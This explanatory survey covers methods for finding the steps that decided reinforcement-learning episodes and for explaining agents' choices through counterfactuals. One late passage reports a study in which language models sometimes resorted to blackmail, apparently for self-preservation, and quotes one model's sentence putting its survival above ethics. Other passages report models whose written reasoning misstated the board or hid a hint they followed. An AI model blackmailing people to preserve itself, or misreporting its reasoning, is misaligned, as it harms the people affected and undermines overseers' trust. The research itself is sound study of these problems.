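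Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves, since many of the correct moves were sacrifices. They changed the activations to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Leela's value output had also rated the correct move above the chosen one in 97% of them. Quoting the decoded line to explain the chosen move would therefore describe a move Leela did not choose.

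### Planning in language models

Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information about later text may simply be useful for predicting the current token. This information is also not present everywhere. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes used to predict the token eight places ahead in general text did no better than guesses based on how common each token is.

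Rhyme is a good test case because the end of a line constrains the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires a plan to affect both the later target and the text that prepares for it, according to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. The edit at the corridor's entrance provided the same kind of evidence by changing the push that came first. *What's the plan?* (2026) similarly requires evidence of both forward and backward planning, and reports finding it for rhymes in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

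Some research on agents built from language models stops at the first step, prediction. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses probes to test whether a model's state just before an action contains information about an upcoming need for memory, and it describes its claims as predictive rather than causal.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also write out a plan before they act, but the text may not describe how they chose the action. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a game on a 3 × 3 board in which the model wrote that its move would force the opponent to block in a certain square and lead to a win. That square was already occupied, and the model had also miscounted the pieces, yet its move was optimal. Under the usual rules of noughts and crosses, with X moving first, both free squares lose, so either move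 would have counted as optimal. In a second position, the model described a board with six empty squares as having one, and again chose an optimal move. The researchers think the model responds to features of the prompt instead of searching ahead, and they use its activations, not its written reasoning, to test this.

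## Which steps decided an episode

An episode can run to thousands of steps, and most of them may make no difference to how it ends. Someone who wants to know why an agent lost a game has to find the few that did. Researchers call these steps "important" or "critical", but they use the words for three different things:

- *Stakes*: how much the return depends on which action the agent takes at that step.
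- *Contribution*: how much the action it took changed the result of this episode.
- *Teaching value*: how much somebody learns about the agent from seeing the step.

On the cleaning robot's dry trip, the stakes are highest in the top middle square, directly above the puddle. Going right there is worth 9 and going down is worth 5, a difference of 4. The difference on the starting square is 2.29. But someone who doesn't know the penalty for the puddle learns more from the starting square, where the robot's choice to go up shows that the penalty is at least 1.71. Going right from the top middle square shows almost nothing about the penalty, because the charger is two moves away by either route.

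How much that move to the right contributed depends on which move replaces it. The trip's return would have been 3.24 lower if the robot had stepped down, but only 1.39 lower if it had gone back to the left.

### How much is at stake in a choice

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use stakes to make short video summaries of an agent's behaviour. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

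I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The program runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five highest-scoring moments. It shows each in a 40-step clip so that viewers can see what led up to it and what followed.

Other gaps between Q-values are just as easy to compute, and they can rank states differently. Suppose an agent has three actions in each of two states:

| Measure | Q-values 10, 9.5, −50 | Q-values 10, 2, 1 |
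|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 60 | 9 |
| Best minus average | 20.2 | 5.7 |
| Best minus second best | 0.5 | 8 |

The left-hand state has two almost equally good actions and one disastrous one, while the right-hand state has only one good action. Subtracting the worst action's value from the best action's value measures the damage from the worst possible mistake. Subtracting the second-best action's value instead measures how much it matters that the agent picks the best action.

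*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defines a state as critical if the Q-value of the best action exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. This difference is the expected loss from acting at random. A second definition, which needs no Q-values, counts a state as critical if the policy's entropy there is low, meaning that the policy puts most of its probability on a few actions. Huang and colleagues train their agents with an algorithm that rewards randomness, so a policy should strongly favor particular actions only where the choice matters.

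These two definitions can disagree. A policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q takes the two good actions in the left-hand state 62% and 38% of the time, and the best action in the right-hand state more than 99.9% of the time. The right-hand state is therefore more critical by entropy but less critical by best minus average. Huang and colleagues found the Q-values more reliable in practice, because a policy can learn to exploit quirks of the environment to raise its entropy.

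### What viewers learned from critical moments

Amir and Amir tested their HIGHLIGHTS summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. Their odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The early clips misled people, apparently because they showed the best agent taking risks. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes, and there HIGHLIGHTS did not make them more confident in their choices.

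Huang and colleagues wanted people to notice when the states an agent treats as critical differ from the ones they would choose. A passenger might decline to ride in a car if stopping at an empty crosswalk is classed as critical, or might watch the car closely if a pedestrian stepping into the road outside a crosswalk is not.

In the first study, 72 people saw either hand-picked critical states from Pong or a statement that the agent won 95% of its games. Trust fell sharply when people saw the agent take a wrong action in a critical state, but not significantly when a critical state was missing or a superfluous one was included. Almost half of the people who saw only correct states still chose to take over from the agent in a similar situation.

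The second study, with 60 people, used two trained driving policies. The better one crashed every 700 steps on average, while the weaker one crashed every 640 and failed in some simple traffic situations. People who saw ten critical states from each policy were significantly more willing to take control from the weaker one, but people who saw a one-minute drive or random states were not. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Seeing critical states also made people less inclined to take over from either policy.

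Both methods rely on the agent's own Q-values, so a summary can leave out a danger that the agent hasn't learned to recognise. Amir and Amir suggest that this may be why their summaries of the less trained agents were less useful.

### Why high stakes do not make a good lesson

Five clips of the same narrow escape may all have high stakes, but the last four add little to a summary. Amir and Amir tried a version that compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the one with the higher stakes, so that less critical but different moments can stay in. In an experiment with 48 people, this version made the odds of identifying the better agent 4.2 times as high in the hardest comparison, between the agents with 200 and 400 episodes of training. It made no significant difference in the two easier comparisons.

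A more direct approach is to choose the examples from which a person could best reconstruct the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) study such summaries in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*. The choice of examples depends on an assumption about how people learn. According to Lage and colleagues, earlier work assumed that viewers do inverse reinforcement learning, working out the reward from the agent's behaviour. Such a viewer would learn more about the puddle from the robot's first move than from its third, whereas a viewer who only memorised the robot's move in each square would learn one move from either.

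### Predicting the result from the record

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides methods for finding critical states into those that analyse recorded trajectories and those that interact with the environment. Methods that interact with the environment can change an action and measure its effect on the final result, whereas recordings show only which steps correlate with a good result.

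Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, work from recordings. They need only the states, actions and rewards of many episodes, without access to the agent's network. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order, first summarises each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then turns each summary into a number f. When the final reward is a continuous quantity, the model predicts it as a weighted sum:

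final reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

The weights show which of the T steps matter, but they are the same for every episode, so they describe positions such as "step 30" rather than particular events. To explain a single game, Guo and colleagues also look for steps that correlate strongly with the heavily weighted ones. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, 2023) takes a similar approach, predicting the return from video and masking frames to see which ones the prediction depends on.

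A step can predict the result of an episode without having decided it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, where the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. If so, the decisive move came earlier, when the agent moved the paddle to the wrong place. The last steps predict the result very well because the agent is already losing by then.

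Guo and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted steps affect the result. They forced a Pong agent to act randomly at 30 steps that EDGE had often marked as critical, and its win rate fell by 65 percentage points. Random actions at steps chosen by the other methods reduced it by at most 30 points. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, EDGE helped explain the runner's losses to a blocker that deliberately fell over. The runner won 35 percentage points more often when the researchers hid the blocker from it at the critical steps.

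### Replacing actions that do not matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, change actions from the start. They train a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a different, randomly chosen one. The mask learns to replace as many actions as it can without affecting the agent's results:

minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|, while replacing at least a fraction c of the actions

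Here η is the expected total reward. Without the condition on c, the mask could score perfectly by never replacing an action. After training, a state's importance is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action in that state. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball travels towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original's by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. To check whether the steps marked as critical really are, Cheng and colleagues use a test from EDGE. They replay a recorded game up to the longest unbroken run of critical steps, substitute random actions during that run, and then let the agent finish. The fidelity score is

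log(d / d_max) − log(l / T)

where d is the size of the change in reward, d_max is the largest change possible, l is the length of the run and T is the length of the game. If randomising 10% of a game changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is log 5, or 1.61.

StateMask had the highest fidelity in every game. This result is less surprising given that the mask's training and the test both use random replacements. It also provides little evidence about HIGHLIGHTS. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS as the source of one of the methods they compared, but their version ranks states by the state value V(s), which can be high even if every action in the state is equally good.

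Taking random actions at the steps StateMask selected lowered the Pong agent's win rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for EDGE. In Connect 4, the drops were 35 and 33 points, a difference within the variation between runs. In a survey of 41 people, 71% said StateMask's highlights best matched their intuition when the agent was near-optimal, and 59% said so when it was weaker. The survey measures whether an explanation is plausible, so a correct explanation of an odd policy might score badly.

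The mask can also miss decisive steps. If randomising a good move would lower the score by 2 points and randomising a blunder would raise it by 2, the mask can randomise both without changing the average score. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that steps with opposite effects may cancel out in this way.

### Restarting training from critical steps

If certain steps decide the result, practising them should help. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified mask to choose where an agent should resume training. It assumes that a random action is never better on average than the policy's own. Replacing the policy's actions with random ones then cannot raise the expected return, so the mask can be trained to maximise the masked agent's reward plus a small bonus for each replacement. This made training the mask 16.8% faster on average, with similar fidelity.

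The assumption is doubtful for an agent that still makes serious mistakes. When the agent's action is worse than a random one, replacing it increases the reward, so the mask marks the mistake as unimportant. In the StateMask experiments, simply maximising the masked agent's reward had already given less faithful explanations for poorly trained policies.

RICE improves an agent by running it through an episode, finding the most critical state, and sometimes starting the next training episode there. Other training episodes begin at the usual starting point. The agent also receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table gives average rewards in four of the tasks. The last two columns differ only in how the program picked the restart state.

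| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Restarts only from critical states | Mixed restarts, random states | Mixed restarts, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

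Choosing critical states clearly helped in driving and network defence but made little difference for Hopper. Restarting only from critical states left the driving agent worse than before, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Using critical states for a quarter or half of the restarts usually worked best.

These gains show that critical states are often good places to practise, which doesn't necessarily mean they decided the original episode. Cheng and colleagues point out that an agent may already choose the right action in a critical state, so it gains little by returning there. The method also needs a simulator and an agent that already reaches most of the states a good policy would visit.

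### Ranking whole episodes

Importance scores for single steps can be averaged to rank whole trajectories. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply the gap between the best and worst Q-values by a measure of closeness to the goal:

I(trajectory) = average over its steps of [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)] × |V(s) / V(final state)|

They tested this on good and bad trajectories collected throughout training. In Lunar Lander, the five highest-ranked trajectories had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. Ranking by the Q-value gap alone selected trajectories with an average reward of 117 that all ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the results differed only slightly, with 68.8 steps against 70.

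Clifford F and colleagues then forced a different action at each step of the top trajectory and let the policy continue. Every alternative to the trajectory selected with their measure was worse, but some alternatives to the one selected with the Q-value gap were better.

This is good evidence that the measure finds successful episodes, but weaker evidence that it finds important ones, because weighting each step by closeness to the goal favours success. A crash caused by one bad decision might rank near the bottom, though it could be the episode a designer most needs to see. Clifford F and colleagues also found that when all the trajectories come from a fully trained agent, most are almost equally good and ranking them explains little. For such agents, they suggest looking for a few critical states within a single trajectory.

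### Resampling a line of reasoning

Researchers can also treat a language model's written reasoning as a trajectory, with each sentence as a step and the answer as the result. Replaying it is easy because they can cut the text at any sentence and let the model continue from there.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult maths problems. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, with an average length of 144 sentences. At every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. They then compared the answers, using only those replacements whose meaning differed from the original sentence:

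importance(S) = D_KL[answers with S replaced ‖ answers with S kept]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. If there are two possible answers and the correct one appears 50% of the time without a sentence and 90% with it, the sentence's importance is 0.51.

Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step were the most important. A simpler method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, ranked calculations highest. Both results make sense, because a calculation changes the answer the model can give at that moment, but if an earlier plan made the calculation inevitable, the model will repeat it after someone removes it.

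Such repetition is a problem for resampling too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea no longer appears anywhere in the rest of the text. They call the number of attempts needed the idea's *resilience*, and they measure the idea's importance using only continuations where it never appears.

They applied this to a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Some of the models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In all four models tested, such statements disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail (importance 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail mattered more. The finding about self-preservation covers only written statements, and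 a tendency towards it could still influence a model without appearing in the text.

The choice of replacement also matters here. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on average, and the models often ignored them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated in that context had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A random action in a game may be just as unlikely under the policy as a handwritten sentence is under a language model.

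Sometimes no single step decides the result. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer portions of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. As the portion grew, the model became more likely to give the wrong answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence.

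### Three hard cases

Suppose a robot has two chances to pick up a key, takes a key both times, and earns 10 for opening a door that needs only one. Replacing either pickup leaves the result at 10, so each appears to contribute nothing, but replacing both reduces it to 0. StateMask would do best by replacing one pickup and protecting the other. Its objective doesn't favor either, so it could label one critical and the other irrelevant. Shapley values would credit each pickup with 5, the average of the 10 it adds if it comes first in the order and the 0 it adds if it comes second. Macar and colleagues' method works if the second step repeats the first, since it removes both steps. But if two different arguments each lead a model to the same answer, removing one will still have no effect.

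An error that the policy later repairs causes a different problem. Suppose a win is worth 10 and a loss 0. An agent that is certain to win makes a blunder that cuts its chance to 50%, then finds the only saving move and wins. The blunder seems harmless, because the agent would also have won with a sound move in its place. The saving move gets all the credit, because the agent would have lost without it, even though it was necessary only because of the blunder. Accurate value estimates would reveal both steps, since the expected return drops from 10 to 5 at the blunder and rises back to 10 at the saving move.

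The third case is a disastrous action that the agent would never take, as in the state with Q-values of 10, 9.5 and −50. StateMask would replace the best action with one of the other two at random, for an average loss of 30.25, compared with 8.5 in the state with values of 10, 2 and 1. StateMask would therefore tend to protect the state with the disastrous action. Best minus worst also ranks that state higher. If the replacement were sampled from the agent's own policy, as it is when reasoning is resampled, it would nearly always be the action worth 9.5, and the loss would be only 0.5.

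The larger figure is useful to someone worried about a malfunction or about handing control to another driver. The smaller one better describes what the agent's own choice contributed. Amir and Amir acknowledge that subtracting the worst action's value from the best action's value may make little sense when there are many actions and the agent would never consider the worst. The estimate of −50 may also be inaccurate if the agent hardly ever tried that action in training, but it would still put the state at the top of the summary.

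## What would have happened after a different action

Replacing actions at random shows how much a step mattered, but someone who asks about a step usually has a particular alternative in mind. They might ask why the cleaning robot went up instead of right. An answer to such a question is a *contrastive explanation*, and the alternative case it describes is a *counterfactual*.

### Loans, taxis and chess positions

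For a classifier, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that changes the output. If a program rejects a loan application, the explanation might be that it would have accepted the same application with an income $500 higher. Deshmukh, R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, write the search for such an input as

minimise loss(f(x), desired output) + k‖x − x₀‖²

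Here f is the classifier and x₀ is the original input. The first term penalises the wrong output, the second penalises large changes, and k sets the balance between them.

A policy also turns an input into an output, so the same search can find the most similar state in which an agent would act differently. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this often does little to explain the agent's action. The cause may be an earlier event, as when an agent heads for a blue lock because it picked up a blue key. It may also be a goal or a plan. A self-driving taxi might take a long route to fetch a second passenger, and no change to the road ahead would explain that. A state can also look similar but be unreachable. In one of their examples, a search looks for a chess position in which a certain move would be best. It finds one that closely resembles the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads to it.

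They therefore widen the definition to cover five things that could have been different:

| Difference | Example for a self-driving taxi |
|---|---|
| Features of the state | With a free lane on the left, it would have overtaken |
| Goal | If it had been delivering this passenger, it would have taken the shorter route |
| Objective | If it had put safety above speed, it would have slowed down |
| Unexpected event | If nothing had blocked the shorter road, it would have taken it |
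| Social expectation | If the law had allowed it, it would have stopped at the door |

The outcome can be an action, a plan or a policy, which makes fifteen combinations. A passenger is unlikely to ask why the taxi changed its steering angle slightly, but might well ask about the route.

Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, says a counterfactual should be valid (the agent would act differently), reachable, recent, plausible and likely to lead to the stated outcome. Gajcin also studies semifactuals, which describe a change that would make no difference, such as raising the cleaning robot's puddle penalty from 4 to 400. People rated these explanations highly, but the explanations had no significant effect on how well people understood the agent.

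### Three changes to one trip

These questions ask what would have to differ for the agent to act otherwise. People also ask what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. The answer depends on what the agent does next, so there are three kinds of counterfactual. Let π be the agent's policy, s the state in which it chose action a, and b the alternative action.

- *Different action:* the agent takes b once and then follows π. This compares Q_π(s, b) with Q_π(s, a), where the subscript gives the policy that chooses the later actions.
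- *Different policy:* the agent follows another policy, π′, from s to the end. This compares V_π′(s) with V_π(s).
- *Different state:* the policy stays the same, but the state becomes s′. One can search for an s′ in which π chooses b, or pick an s′ and watch what π does there.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork. Reaching its goal is worth 10, each step costs 1, and there is no discounting.

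| What the robot does | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its policy along the usual road | 5 | 5 |
| Turns left once, after which its policy turns back | 7 | 3 |
| Follows a policy that keeps left | 3 | 7 |

Turning left is worse under this policy, even though the left road is the shortest way to the goal. Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that left is worse, without seeing that this depends on the policy. A counterfactual of the third kind might show that the robot would turn left if a barrier closed its usual road, but it would not show the return from either action.

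The forced turn is a one-time exception to the policy. If the policy instead always chose "go left" at the fork and was otherwise unchanged, the robot would turn back at the next square, return to the fork, go left again and never arrive.

If the robot's policy is optimal, a forced action can't mislead people about the road in this way. The robot would act optimally after the forced action, so a lower return would mean that every policy starting with that action is worse. The problem arises with imperfect policies, which are the ones designers most need to understand.

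Forcing a single move from the square one step along the left road could reveal the mistake. The goal is two steps from that square, so continuing returns 8 if the robot takes the last step by itself, while turning back returns 4. But the robot never visits that square, so someone watching its usual trips would have no reason to ask about it.

### One forced action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) shows people the result of a single different action. Its method, COViz, runs an agent that drives on a simulated highway. In each state, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets the policy continue for a few steps, and then resets the simulator to that state. Viewers see the real car and the alternative one in the same video.

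To choose which moments to show, COViz compares the value estimates at the ends of the two paths:

importance = |V(end of actual path) − V(end of alternative path)|

Amitai and colleagues also tried choosing states by the gaps between the Q-values of the available actions, as HIGHLIGHTS does. In those states, the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path, and the two trajectories were almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of a single one.

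In two studies, people watched four scenes for each of three agents and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized, such as driving fast or changing lanes. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

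The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone, although just over half of the people in the second study ranked it last. Part of the improvement may have come from comparing reward bars rather than from the videos, because the combined display had bars for both actions and the bars-only display had them only for the chosen action. Amitai and colleagues describe each single explanation as better than guessing, but guessing between two rewards would be right 50% of the time.

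These viewers used alternative trajectories to work out what an agent valued. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) explains the reward function itself.

### A policy built from the question

Some questions describe more than one action. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, a user can ask why an agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program turns the second route into a policy by adding a bonus, Q_I, to the agent's learned Q-values, Q_t:

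Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The rewards used to learn the bonus favour the actions in the user's question. They shrink with distance d from the starting state by a factor of e^(−(d/σ)²), so 37% of the reward remains at a distance of σ and almost none at 3σ. The new policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to the agent's own behaviour.

At the fork, the choice of σ could reverse the answer. If the bonus fades after one step, the robot turns back and its return is 3, but if it lasts for the whole left road, the return is 7. A user who doesn't know σ can't tell whether the explanation is about one turn or a whole route.

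The paper's formula bases the size of the bonus on the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards, which is zero at the fork because every step gives a reward of −1. A designer would need to base the bonus on the Q-values instead, and it would have to exceed 2 to make the robot turn left.

The program then simulates both policies and translates their states into concepts such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap". The explanation lists the outcomes that occur on one path but not the other. In a pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations and tended to prefer explanations that described a whole policy and gave a lot of information. The survey measured preferences and did not test what people learned from the explanations. The task was also so simple that the best single action was usually obvious.

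Contrast may not make an explanation easier to understand, although this is often assumed. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differed from one people already knew. The complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. Leaving out the shared parts saves reading, but people then have to keep referring to the other policy.

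### Answers from a causal graph

A program can also answer "why not?" without simulating a whole trajectory. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses an *action influence model*, a graph of how quantities in the environment affect one another. Each arrow is labeled with an action. In a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots when the agent builds a depot.

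A person draws the arrows in the causal graph, and regression estimates the strength of each effect from the states, actions and rewards recorded during training. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from it to the reward and keeps only the first and last links, so that a long chain doesn't overwhelm the reader.

Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model calculates that barracks would be the better choice if it had three. The program compares these two numbers and generates the explanation that more depots serve the agent's goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. It answers a question about a different action by comparing two states, and it leaves out the useful detail that three depots would have changed the decision.

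Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people, in four groups of 30. Participants watched clips of the game, asked "why" and "why not" questions, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction scored 2 points and "I don't know" scored 1, so a person who answered "I don't know" every time would get 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
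| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than a list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed version was not significantly better than either, and none of the explanations had a significant effect on trust.

Madumal and colleagues also used the equations to predict the agent's actions. With linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft but only 56.9% of the time for a walking robot, whose continuous movements don't suit the method.

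The arrows in these graphs come from a person and the equations come from records of what happened, so a graph could be accurate even if the agent's network contained nothing like it. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore goes too far in describing the graphs as capturing causal relationships in the agent's knowledge of the world.

### States where the agent would act differently

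*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) creates new states directly. It trains one network to alter a state so that it resembles states in which the agent takes a different action, and a second network to distinguish altered states from real ones. An altered state can look realistic but be impossible to reach from the current state.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search only among reachable states. Their program tries sequences of actions in the environment and gives each sequence three scores between 0 and 1, with lower scores being better:

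- R is the number of actions, scaled to this range.
- F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose all of these actions itself.
- S is 1 minus the probability that the agent takes the desired action at the end.

The method selects the sequence with the lowest weighted sum of the three measures, among those that end in a state where the agent takes the desired action. Suppose a sequence uses 2 actions out of a limit of 20, the agent would choose them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the desired action follows in 8 of 10 simulations. If each weight is 1, the sum is 2/20 + (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) + (1 − 8/10) = 0.1 + 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.85.

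Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which was designed for images, in a small game about shooting a dragon. The agent took the desired action in all of RACCER's states, and all of those states obeyed the rules of the game. For GANterfactual-RL, the figures were 58% and 76%. But RACCER found a state for only 75.4% of the questions, mainly because a well-trained agent would never take some of the requested actions.

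In a study of 121 people, those who saw RACCER's states predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, significantly more often than the other group (71%). But they were no better than the others at choosing between two agents with different priorities.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applies both methods to a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. The agent decides where to collect bikes, where to take them and how many to move. GANterfactual-RL needed about 50,000 seconds of training and then produced an explanation in under a millisecond, but 18% of the states it generated broke basic rules, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it could hold. RACCER needed no training and broke no rules, but took 191 seconds per explanation. A faster version that searches possible futures took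 35 seconds, and one that changes the agent's recent past took 71 seconds.

All the methods found an answer for 99% of the states, but the question was easier than in the dragon game. Because there were so many possible actions, Gajcin and colleagues accepted any state in which the agent did something different. This doesn't answer someone who asks why the agent didn't send five bikes to a particular station.

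RACCER favours states that the agent is likely to reach by itself. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) instead shows people how the agent behaves in states it rarely reaches, to help them predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Partway through an episode, a second policy takes over, steers the agent to such a state, and then returns control to the original policy. At the fork, the second policy could put the robot on the left road, where people would see it turn back.

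Researchers tested the method with an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one of four rooms and usually failed from another. People watched ten videos, then tried to pick the agent's behaviour in the unfamiliar room from three options. Those who had seen the agent start in varied places were right 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Those who had seen critical states from ordinary runs scored 15%, and those who had seen random runs scored 4%, so these videos apparently misled them. Each group had only ten people. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the groups did not differ significantly.

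### The nearest policy with a given return

A designer may want to know how little a policy would have to change to perform better or worse. COUNTERPOL, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, searches for such a policy:

minimise |J(π) − target return| + k D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

J(π) is the policy's average return and π₀ is the original policy. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states visited. The formula is the same as the classifier's, except that a policy replaces the input and a return replaces the label. A measure of behaviour could also be used instead of the return.

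In a pole-balancing task, the researchers started with a policy that had an average return of 235.6. New policies with target returns of 50, 250 and 450 averaged 48.6, 245.0 and 450.6. Lunar Lander is a more informative example. Under the original policy, the lander descended slowly at first, fell quickly from about halfway down and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100 instead of the original 50, it descended steadily and landed a little further left. With a target of 0, it fell freely and landed outside the flags.

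These comparisons suggest what to fix, but the new policy may not be the smallest change that reaches the target. Staying close to π₀ made the target hard to reach, so the program regularly replaces π₀ with the latest policy. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between replacements, but not its total distance from the original. Going from a return of 500 to 50 in the pole-balancing task took an average of 833 replacements. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that when the target is the highest possible return, their method is equivalent to a standard family of training algorithms, so the explanation it produces is the agent after further training.

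The search can also miss a better policy. At the fork, an occasional left turn returns 3, which is less than the usual 5, so training would make left turns rarer unless the robot also learned to continue past the next square. So the search might never reach a target of 7, even if there were a shorter road.

### When the alternative future is wrong

The methods need different things before they can answer a question:

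| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| COViz (Amitai and colleagues) | A simulator that can return to a saved state, and value estimates |
| Policy from a question (*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*) | A given or learned model of the environment, and a list of concepts |
| Action influence model (Madumal and colleagues) | A causal graph drawn by a person, and logged transitions |
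| *GANterfactual-RL* | Logged states and actions |
| RACCER (Gajcin and Dusparic) | An environment that can restart from the state in question |
| Exploration from unusual states (Frost and colleagues) | An environment and a second policy that explores it |
| COUNTERPOL (Deshmukh and colleagues) | The policy's parameters and many new episodes |

Restarting from a chosen state sometimes takes extra work. For the bike-sharing scheme, Gajcin and colleagues had to add this feature to the simulator. A real city can't be reset to an earlier state, so explaining a decision made there requires a simulator or a model learned from logs.

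A learned model is likely to be least accurate about the action the agent didn't take, because most of its data come from what the agent usually does. Suppose a model predicts each move on the usual road correctly 99% of the time and each move on the left road 90% of the time, with independent errors. It will predict all five moves of the usual trip correctly 95% of the time, but all three moves on the left road only 73% of the time. Checking its predictions against the agent's usual trips would give almost no information about its accuracy on the left road.

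The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the causal graph from the agent's experience, so nobody has to draw it, but the graph can miss links that the agent hasn't explored. In a StarCraft task, the agent had not explored building more workers, so the graph had no link from the number of workers to the amount of money. An answer to "why not build another worker?" based on this graph would leave out the extra money the worker would bring in.

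A single simulated alternative future can be misleading even if the simulator is perfect. Suppose each road at the fork has an independent 50% chance of a four-step delay. The left road then returns 7 or 3, for an average of 5, while the usual road returns 5 or 1, for an average of 3. But in one comparison out of four, only the left road is delayed, so it returns 3 and the usual road returns 5, even though the left road is better on average.

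Repeating the simulation helps, but a few runs don't give a precise estimate. RACCER used ten runs to estimate how likely the agent was to take the desired action. If the agent takes it in nine of the ten, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

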